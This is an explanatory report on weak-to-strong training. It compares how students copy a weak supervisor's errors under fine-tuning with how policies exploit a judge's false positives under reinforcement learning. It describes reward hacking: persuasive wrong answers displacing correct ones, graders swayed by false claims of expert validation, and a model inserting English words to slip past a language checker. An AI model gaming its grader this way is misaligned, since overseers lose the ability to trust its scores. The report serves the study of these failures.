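# Copying and exploiting supervisor errors in weak-to-strong training

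## What is weak-to-strong training, and how can it fail?

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model on labels or scores from a less capable supervisor, which can be a person or a smaller model. Researchers study it because people may eventually have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. The supervisor makes mistakes, and a stronger model trained on its labels may correct them or copy them. If the model is instead trained to get high scores from the supervisor, it may learn to produce work that the supervisor wrongly approves.

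### Why the supervisor might be the weaker party

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the text in an enormous collection. The pretrained model has learned a great deal but does not readily follow instructions, so developers train it further on human judgement. People write examples of good answers or rate the model's answers, and this training makes the kind of answer they approve of more likely.

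All of this depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that founded this line of research, asks what happens when they can't. Its example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives nearly the same example and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

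This problem is hard to study directly because if nobody can check a superhuman system's work, nobody can check whether its training succeeded. Burns and colleagues therefore studied a smaller version of the problem, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman system. They chose tasks with known correct answers, withheld those answers from the large model during training, and used them afterwards to grade it. The experiments are quick, need no human raters, and work with any pair of models and almost any task.

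The large model is trained to reproduce the small model's labels, including the errors, but researchers hope it can outperform the small model because of what it learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably already represents whether a given piece of code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to indicate which task the researchers want done, and labels that are mostly right might be enough for that.

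Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their small-scale experiments differ from the real problem, and two of the differences matter for the rest of this report. First, future models will have trained on huge amounts of human writing and will probably predict human judgements very well, including human mistakes, whereas today's large models have had no special practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiments than it will be later. Second, today's large models have already seen human-level work, or something close to it, on most of the test tasks during pretraining. Skills that no human text displays may be harder to draw out.

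### Labels, rewards and judges

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on inputs paired with target outputs, called labels. A label might be a whole essay or a single word such as "correct". For each pair, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the label slightly more probable, without checking whether the label is true.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of labels of this kind. The model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) uses a version in which the policy writes eight solutions to the same school arithmetic problem. Solutions that score above the average of the eight become more likely, and those below it less likely.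 The updated policy then writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final number with a known answer or running code against tests. No such program exists for most of what people ask of a language model, so developers use a second model to provide the reward.

One kind of scoring model is a reward model. People (or, in weak-to-strong work, a weak supervisor) look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to assign each response a single number, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models trained under weak supervision, uses the standard rule for turning two such numbers into a prediction, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

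probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers can then use the reward model to provide the reward for training a policy. When the choices came from people, the two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Only the second stage is reinforcement learning, since the first is supervised learning that fits the reward model to fixed choices.

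The other kind of scoring model is a judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to assess outputs. Its verdict serves as the reward. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, describes the graders in some of OpenAI's training as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) Wang uses a very simple judge. It receives a maths problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and is prompted to say whether the solution's final answer is correct, yes or no. The reward depends on how much more probable "yes" is than "no".

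### The three models and the gap between them

The standard experiment uses three models. The weak supervisor is usually a small pretrained model that researchers fine-tune on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples and, because it is small, gets many of them wrong. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that researchers fine-tune only on the supervisor's labels. The strong ceiling is a second copy of the larger pretrained model, which they fine-tune on correct labels to show how well the student could have done with a perfect supervisor.

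All three take the same test, which the researchers mark with correct answers. Burns and colleagues summarise the outcome in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student scored 60%, 1 if it scored 90%, and −0.1 if it scored 57%, which is below the supervisor's score.

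EleutherAI, a research group that works with open-source models, points out something odd about this measure. A student that learned to predict its supervisor's labels perfectly would fully succeed at its fine-tuning task but have a PGR of 0, so good results depend on the student predicting those labels imperfectly.

PGR is a ratio, so it is unstable when the supervisor and ceiling have similar scores. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling 62%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't distinguish errors the student copied from the supervisor from errors it made on its own. Suppose the test in the earlier example has 100 yes-or-no questions, so the supervisor gets 40 wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. The student may have corrected 15 of the supervisor's errors and copied the other 25. Or it may have corrected 25, copied 15, and made 10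 new errors on questions the supervisor answered correctly. The PGR is 0.5 in both cases, so measuring copying requires looking separately at the questions the supervisor got wrong.

### One mistake, copied or exploited

A problem from Wang's experiments shows what a supervisor's mistake can look like. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. How many did they draw altogether? The policy's solution worked out, in clear and well-ordered sentences, that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the solution.

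A hypothetical grader with this weakness consistently gives high marks to arithmetic solutions with fluent, complete working and does not catch a wrong final sum. Wording can also sway real graders. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted persuasive sentences into incorrect maths solutions, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the response. Language models often gave those solutions higher scores, though the mathematics had not changed. Flattery and false credentials are cruder than fluent working, but all three can raise a score without making the answer more correct.

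The imagined grader can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong output that the supervisor accepts, such as the solution that ends in 31. A false negative is a correct output that the supervisor rejects. An example would be a solution consisting only of "5 + 8 + 28 = 41", if the grader rejected it for not showing enough working.

In supervised fine-tuning, a researcher collects a thousand solutions, has the grader mark each one "correct" or "incorrect", and fine-tunes a stronger model, the student, to predict those marks. The student may be able to add 5, 8 and 28, but the grader marked the solution that ends in 31 "correct", and training pushes the student toward that label. If the trained student passes such solutions, it is showing error imitation, which means giving the supervisor's wrong answer on inputs where the supervisor is wrong. The damage is limited because training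 the student doesn't create more of these solutions. If 5% of the solutions in a test collection are fluent and end in a wrong sum, copying the grader's error lowers the student's accuracy on that collection by 5 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning removes that limit. The stronger model is the policy and writes the solutions itself, while the grader supplies the reward. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the picture problem. Four are fluent and correct, two are fluent but give the wrong answer, 31, and two are correct but terse. The grader accepts all six fluent attempts and rejects the terse ones, so training makes both the correct and the wrong fluent attempts more likely and the terse ones less likely. If this continues until the terse style disappears and the two fluent kinds have grown in proportion, the grader's acceptance rate rises from 75% to 100%, while the share of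 wrong answers rises from a quarter to a third.

This is error exploitation, in which the student shifts its outputs toward wrong answers that the supervisor scores highly. It can happen without any intent to deceive. Fluent answers earned the same reward whether they were right or wrong, so training did not favor the right ones, and it penalized correct answers that were not fluent. The size of the shift depends mainly on two things the example doesn't specify: whether the policy can produce fluent wrong solutions more easily than fluent right ones, and whether the grader gives the wrong ones higher scores. If the grader rewarded elaborate working for its own sake, the share of wrong answers could rise well above a third.

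If a grader passes some bad solutions, a student trained on its verdicts learns to pass them too, while a policy rewarded by the grader learns to write them. The same false positives cause both failures, but only the policy determines which solutions are graded.

### Where the evidence comes from

The best-known weak-to-strong experiments test the first situation. Burns and colleagues tested students on classifying language, choosing the first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. They measured accuracy on all three tasks, and students were usually more accurate than their supervisors. The third task produces reward models, which developers use in reinforcement learning, but Burns and colleagues "do not study the RL step". They leave to future work whether a reward model trained this way would remain reliable when someone optimises a policy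 against it.

Newer work has kept to the same kind of test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of Anthropic's 2026 project, use three sets of two-way classification problems: which of two chat responses is better, whether a maths solution is right, and whether a piece of code is right. One method they tried uses reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one, but they judged it by PGR on held-out labels too.

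Developers rely on reinforcement learning for the models they release. OpenAI uses it to train its reasoning models, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning. Neither document shows how much of the reward comes from supervisors weaker than the model in training. When a program checks answers against known results, a wrong answer gets no reward, however fluent it is. Supervisor errors are a concern when a person or a model has to judge the answer, which is also when the supervisor is most likely to be weaker than the model it supervises.

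A student that scores 75% after training under a supervisor that scores 60% has avoided some of the supervisor's mistakes. But if that student is then used as a grader, it is still wrong about a quarter of the time on a fixed set of solutions, and a policy trained against it may produce solutions unlike those in the set. The question here is how much we can learn about training a policy against such a grader from the encouraging results on labels. We first need to ask whether copying errors always belongs to supervised learning and exploiting them to reinforcement learning, or whether that is only usually the case.

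## Why is the same error copied in one kind of training and exploited in the other?

Training on labels and training on rewards both move a model toward a target set of probabilities over its outputs. With labels, the target comes from the supervisor's labels for each input. With rewards, it is the model's starting behaviour, shifted toward outputs that score well. Both targets can be derived exactly in a few steps, and together they explain why an error that lowers a student's accuracy by 5 points when it learns from labels can make a policy trained on rewards wrong almost every time.

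### The best possible fit to weak labels

Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises a quantity called cross-entropy. For each training example the model pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the supervisor's label. Write q(y) for how often the supervisor gives label y to inputs of a certain kind, and p(y) for the student's probability of giving that label. The average penalty is then

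cross-entropy = −Σ q(y) log p(y) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy of the supervisor's labels, measures how much they vary, and the student can't change it. KL(q‖p), the KL divergence Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the penalty is smallest when the student reproduces the supervisor's label distribution. Fan (2026) presents this textbook result next to the equivalent one for rewards in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

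The true answer doesn't appear in that formula. Suppose solutions of some kind are always correct, but the supervisor marks them "correct" only 80% of the time. The student's average penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when it says "correct" with probability 0.8. The penalty rises to 0.54 at 0.9 and 0.93 at 0.99, even though those probabilities are closer to the truth.

A student that settles at 0.8 still has "correct" as its more probable answer, so random errors like these do little harm. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, their students became much more accurate than the labels. The harm comes from errors that the student can predict from the input. A weak model's errors are often predictable in this way, because the model gives the same label whenever it sees the same input. A student that fits those labels perfectly repeats all of the supervisor's errors, so its PGR is 0.

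Burns and colleagues expect a student with unlimited training data to copy its supervisor's errors. They approximated this artificially by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's label as an opinion, so the student could copy its supervisor just by reading. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks.

### The best possible policy under a weak judge

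In reinforcement learning the usual aim is a high average reward, minus a charge for moving away from the starting policy. Write π₀ for the starting policy, π for the policy in training and r(y) for the judge's score of output y. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The number β (beta) sets the price of moving away. The best policy for this objective, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, is

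π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* back in. The objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so nothing else can do better. The argument has the same form as the one for labels, with a different target.

It is easier to see what this target does by comparing two outputs, a and b:

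π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

For a given penalty weight β, training multiplies the starting odds of output a over output b by a factor that depends only on the gap between their scores. If a outscores b by 0.1, the odds grow about 2.7-fold at a β of 0.1 and about 148-fold at a β of 0.02. Small differences near the top of the judge's scale can therefore matter a great deal when the penalty is weak. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie. This happens even if the reward is perfect, in which case the policy is repetitive but right. If the judge is flawed, the top-scoring output may be wrong.

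### A judge that is right 95% of the time

Suppose half of a policy's answers to a set of problems are correct, and the judge scores them 0.9. Another 45% are plainly wrong and score 0.1, and the last 5% are wrong but persuasive and score 1.0. If a score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the judge errs only on the persuasive 5%, so its static accuracy is 95%.

The formula gives these policies:

| β | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but persuasive | Mean judge score | KL from start |
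|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.0% | 26.7% | 7.3% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 84.6% | 1.4% | 14.0% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 57.5% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 6.3% | 0.0% | 93.7% | 0.99 | 2.61 |

At first the judge helps a lot, because the policy mostly gains by giving up plainly wrong answers. Accuracy peaks at about 85% when β is near 0.21. By then almost no plainly wrong answers remain, so the policy can raise its score only by replacing correct answers, scored 0.9, with persuasive wrong ones, scored 1.0. When β falls below about 0.043, the policy is right less often than before training. The mean judge score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was steadily improving.

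The table can also be read as a timeline. In simplified training with no KL penalty, each output's probability grows at a rate equal to its score minus the current average. After training for time t, the policy is exactly the one the formula gives for β = 1/t, so training longer has the same effect as using a smaller β. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide some experimental support for this reading in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In their experiments, true quality also rose and then fell as the training score climbed, and the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that the KL result may depend on their training settings.

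By contrast, a student that perfectly copied this judge's accept-or-reject verdicts on the starting policy's outputs would be wrong only on the persuasive 5%, and its error rate would stay at 5% even with a hundred times as much data from the same source.

The collapse in the table depends on the persuasive answers scoring *higher* than the correct ones. If developers used only the verdict as the reward, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, correct and persuasive answers would tie. The odds of a correct answer over a persuasive one would stay at the original ten to one however small β became, and the policy would approach 91% correct. The grader in the picture problem, which accepted fluent solutions whether they were right or wrong, did limited damage for the same reason.

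### Why the more accurate judge can be the worse one to train against

A second judge makes four times as many mistakes as that one. The starting policy again gives correct answers half the time, but now 20% of its answers are wrong in a way that fools the judge, and 30% are plainly wrong. This judge scores correct answers 0.9, misleading ones 0.8 and plainly wrong ones 0.1. It judges 80% of the starting outputs correctly.

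A student that copies verdicts scores 95% with the first judge and 80% with the second. But a policy trained at a β of 0.02 does far better with the second judge, giving correct answers 99.7% of the time, compared with 6% under the first. The second judge accepts many more wrong answers, but it never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, so training doesn't push the policy toward wrong answers.

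The damage to a student that learns from labels depends on how often the supervisor is wrong on the training inputs. The damage to a policy trained to maximise the supervisor's score depends mostly on whether the best-scoring wrong answer it can reach beats the best-scoring right one, and by how much. The supervisor's average accuracy doesn't show this gap. An error that affects one output in a thousand barely changes the accuracy, but with enough optimisation the policy can come to produce that output most of the time.

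The first judge's 95% accuracy was also measured on a particular set of outputs. At a β of 0.02, the judge scores outputs the same way as before, but its verdicts are right on only 6% of what the policy now produces. A student trained on labels may also do worse if it is later given harder inputs, but its training didn't search for those inputs. Reinforcement learning selects outputs for high scores, so the judge's initial error rate doesn't limit the policy's final error rate.

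The example makes the judge look more reliable than a real reward model, because it fixes the score of every kind of output in advance. A real reward model learns its scores from some range of outputs and may extrapolate badly beyond it. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Training a policy against the reward model pushes the policy's outputs beyond the original range, where scores are less closely related to quality than they were in the data.

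### Correct answers that the judge rejects

The errors discussed so far are all false positives. False negatives are just as harmful to a student that learns from labels, because each correct solution it learns to reject reduces its accuracy as much as each wrong one it learns to accept.

When the judge gives a correct answer a low score, training makes that answer rarer, but the policy gains nothing by seeking out more answers of that kind. If another correct answer gets full marks, the policy can move to that one instead. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests an extreme case, using an automatic checker that rejected every answer written in English, which at the start meant nearly all correct answers. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. Another, OLMo, inserted repetitive English words that got past the language detector. Training was slower but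 did not collapse. When the checker instead rejects every answer in some subject, the model has no accepted version to move to and learns nothing from those questions.

The pattern in the errors matters here as it did with labels. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, calls the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and the false-negative rate ρ⁻. When training compares each answer with others to the same problem, errors shrink the learning signal by the factor

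J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones gives a signal 70% as strong as a perfect checker's. Swapping the two rates gives the same result, so false positives are no worse than false negatives if errors are random among the wrong answers and among the right ones. False positives become worse when the checker accepts the same wrong answer every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this point about programs that pass a faulty set of tests. The error doesn't average out over repeated attempts, and a specific wrong program keeps earning reward throughout training.

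The evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives in practice is weaker than the theory might suggest. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with each of two language models as the checker. The smaller checker accepted slightly more of the correct programs than the larger one, but a smaller share of the programs it accepted were correct. Its rewards were not useful, even though it accepted most correct programs. But each checker was used in only one training run, and the paper says the results don't establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

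False negatives can also make a false positive exploitable. In the table, the persuasive answers win because they score 0.1 higher than the correct ones. The judge could have produced that gap by overrating the persuasive answers or by slightly underrating the correct ones. If it had also given the correct answers full marks, there would have been no gap to exploit.

### When can a score be hacked?

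Researchers call it reward hacking when optimising an imperfect score leads to poor results by the standard that the score was meant to capture. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

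J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the judge's score and J₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the judge's score but lowers the true reward. In the table, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 has this effect, raising the judge's score from 0.90 to 0.92 while accuracy falls from 84.6% to 78.6%.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner is worse off. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no two cleaning plans rank in opposite orders under the reward and the owner's values, so the pair is unhackable.

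Under this definition, a score is hackable if some change in policy would raise the score but lower the true reward, and such a change nearly always exists. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary continuously, as a language model's probabilities can, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate every policy the same. This result still holds when only policies that already score close to the maximum are considered.

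A judge can rank every individual output correctly and still give a worse policy a higher score. Suppose three outputs have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the judge scores them 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle output averages 0.9 from the judge but has a true value of 0.5. A policy that gives the best output 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time averages 0.7 on both measures. The true values and the judge's scores are therefore a hackable pair, even though a policy that fully maximised the judge's score would always give the best output.

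The definition adds a proof that high accuracy can't make a score safe to optimise without limit. It is much less useful for distinguishing a dangerous judge from a harmless one, since almost every judge counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that it is arguably too strict. It treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a good behaviour that the judge scores badly counts against the judge as much as a bad behaviour that it scores well, although optimisation is much less likely to find the good behaviour. They also stress that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked.

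*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers worry about. It starts with a score that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs. A policy optimised for that score is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the starting policy's. By this test, the policy at β = 0.02 is hacking the judge, but the policies at β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 are not, since both are still right more than half the time. The correlation between the judge's score and correctness is 0.88 before training. It falls to almost −1 at β = 0.02, because almost all the policy's answers are now either correct ones scored 0.9 or wrong ones scored 1.0.

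They also prove a limit on the damage. Let ρ be the starting correlation, and measure the gains in true reward and in score in units of their standard deviations under the starting policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the outputs have moved. It grows quickly when an output becomes many times more common than it was. In the worked example, the bound at a β of 0.2 guarantees a gain of at least 26 percentage points in accuracy, and the actual gain is about 35. At a β of 0.02 it guarantees only that accuracy falls by no more than 46 points, and accuracy actually falls by 44. A good correlation at the start therefore does offer some protection, but only while the policy stays close to where it began.

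### What the formulas leave out

The formula for rewards describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. Practical algorithms optimise approximations of that objective, and Fan does not claim that they reach its optimum. They also learn only from outputs that the policy actually samples. In the worked example, the persuasive answers are easy to find because a batch of eight attempts contains at least one about a third of the time. If the starting policy instead gave such an answer once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts would have less than a 10% chance of producing even one. The formula does not account for this difficulty, and at a β of 0.005 it would still assign that answer 99.9% of the probability. If the starting policy could never produce an output, however, its probability stays at zero even in the formula.

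This is somewhat reassuring, though probably less than it seems. A network's parameters affect all of its outputs, so rewarding mildly persuasive wrong answers can also raise the probability of more persuasive ones. Later in training, the network may produce outputs that it had almost no chance of producing at the start.

The formula for labels is also idealised, but departures from it are more encouraging, because a student that fits the labels imperfectly may be getting right what its supervisor got wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves bounds showing that a student can improve on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. Real students also see a limited number of examples, usually only a few times each. Researchers can measure how much of the supervisor's error students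 pick up under those conditions by checking their answers to the questions the supervisor got wrong.

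## How far do strong students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

Strong students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes and correct others, and the largest students tend to copy the fewest. Most of the direct evidence comes from the founding paper, which Burns and colleagues published in December 2023. They looked for copying in three ways and then tried to reduce it. Later groups have repeated the basic result with other models, but they have mostly reported the students' scores rather than how many errors the students copied.

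### The founding experiment

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest, GPT-4, took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues paired supervisors and students of many sizes, so they could see how the results changed as the size gap between the two widened.

For the language tasks, they converted 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question, for example, becomes several items, each asking whether a particular answer is correct. They balanced the datasets so that guessing would score 50%. The supervisor trained on correct labels for half of each dataset, then labelled the other half for the student with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the answer is correct.

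In the chess task, the student was given the moves of a game up to the puzzle position, and the supervisor's label was a single move. The third task was to predict people's preferences between ChatGPT responses, and it used OpenAI's data for training reward models.

With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the share of the gap they closed varied a lot between tasks.

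| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Preferences | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

For the language tasks, the paper's introduction reports that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when it learns from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. The results section gives a lower figure for the largest student with the smallest supervisor, a median PGR of about 0.25, or a quarter of the gap.

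GPT-4-family models saw many chess games in pretraining and can attempt the chess puzzles without any fine-tuning. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some large students worse at the puzzles than they were before fine-tuning. These students could still have a PGR of zero or above, because PGR compares a student with its supervisor and not with its own starting point.

A smaller experiment with images tested whether the effect depends on the student's pretraining data including human answers to similar questions. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a classifier built on DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can improve on its supervisor even when its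 pretraining contained no labelled examples.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues first looked for copying by periodically testing students against the correct answers during training on the weak labels. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even though the student was still getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels.

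This resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. But overfitting usually sets in after a model has seen the same examples several times. On the preference task, each example appeared only once, and accuracy began to fall well before the student had gone through the whole dataset. The student must have been learning something about the supervisor's labels that carried over to new questions. Because this lowered its accuracy, it was most likely learning to make the supervisor's mistakes.

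To measure the harm, Burns and colleagues evaluated each student at the point in training when it was most accurate. On the preference task this raised PGR by around 0.05, a large gain given that the usual figure is 0.1. On the language tasks it raised PGR by 0.15 compared with the end of training. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on unseen questions captured only about a third of that gain.

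These gains are slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. They also can't be achieved in practice, because choosing when to stop training requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues describe the procedure as cheating. Still, the gains show that many students were better at some point during training than at the end.

### Counting copied errors

The second, more direct measurement is agreement, the share of test questions that the student and supervisor answer the same way. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes.

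To see why, suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right and the student agrees with it on 75%. At most 60% of the questions can be ones where they agree on the right answer. On at least the other 15%, they agree on a wrong one. The supervisor is wrong on 40% of the questions, so the student has repeated at least three-eighths of its mistakes. In general,

copied errors ≥ agreement − supervisor accuracy

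For yes-or-no questions, the student's accuracy turns this minimum into an exact count. Two models that give different answers to such a question can't both be right or both be wrong. Their disagreements are therefore either supervisor errors that the student corrected or new errors that the student made. The difference between those two numbers is the student's lead in accuracy. Solving for the errors that the student did not correct gives

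copied errors = (1 + agreement − supervisor accuracy − student accuracy) / 2

This settles a question that PGR left open. In the earlier example, where the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, agreement separates the possibilities:

| Agreement | Supervisor errors copied | Supervisor errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25% of questions | 15% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
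| 65% | 15% | 25% | 10% |

Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain fine-tuning had high agreement with their supervisors across all three tasks and all model sizes, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. Students that clearly outperformed their supervisors still repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes.

A student can repeat a supervisor's mistake without having learned it from the supervisor. Some questions are hard enough that the student would have got them wrong anyway, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The accuracy of the strong ceiling, which is the same model trained on correct labels, limits how many of the shared errors this can explain. In the middle row of the table, the student shares the supervisor's error on 20% of the questions. A ceiling with 90% accuracy is wrong on only 10%, so it would be right on at least half of the questions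 where the student shares the supervisor's error.

### Larger students copy less

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller students did, even though a larger model can fit more complicated patterns and so might reproduce the supervisor's labels, errors included, more faithfully. The trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when they measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy.

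On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor is right. In the language tasks, larger students are therefore right more often on the questions their supervisors get wrong. Researchers would want this from weak-to-strong training, and it happened even though training rewarded students for matching the supervisors' labels.

Students that disagree more with their supervisors aren't always more accurate. In chess, too, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, but their PGR fell. A chess position usually offers many bad moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and choose another bad one. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy hardly changed as the students grew, so the larger students were probably replacing some of the supervisor's mistakes with their own. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels.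 The students then imitated the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

The tendency of larger students to copy fewer errors is also hard to explain with a simple theory of copying. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) describe the standard account, in which a student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A larger model can presumably represent more of those errors, so limits on what a student can represent are unlikely to be the whole reason that larger students copy fewer. It is also unclear whether the trend would continue with human supervisors, because large models have had far more practice at predicting human mistakes.

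### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

If students know better than some of the labels, training could give more weight to what they already believe. Burns and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the usual penalty, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss. Write f for the student's probability that the answer is yes, w for the supervisor's probability, and f̂ for the student's own answer rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). With CE standing for cross-entropy,

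loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

The first term rewards the student for matching the supervisor, and the second rewards it for being confident in its own current answer. The number α (alpha) sets the balance. Because of the way cross-entropy works, this is the same as training the student on a blended label:

blended label = (1 − α) × w + α × f̂

Suppose the supervisor gives a wrong solution a 0.8 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.3. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student up toward 0.8. If the label also includes the student's own answer, rounded to 0 and given a weight of α = 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Training then pulls the student down from 0.3 toward 0.2, away from the supervisor's mistake.

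This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if the solution had been right, the student would have moved away from the truth by the same amount. The method helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor and keeps its own answer.

Early in training, the student may not yet have learned what the task is, so its own predictions may be unreliable. Burns and colleagues therefore started α at zero, so that only the supervisor's labels counted, and raised it over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also adjusted the rounding so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes, which relied on knowing in advance that half of the correct answers were yes. The adjustment made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules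 out tasks such as writing essays or computer programs.

The gains were largest where plain fine-tuning had left the most room for improvement. For the largest student with the smallest supervisor, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the students recovered almost the whole gap.

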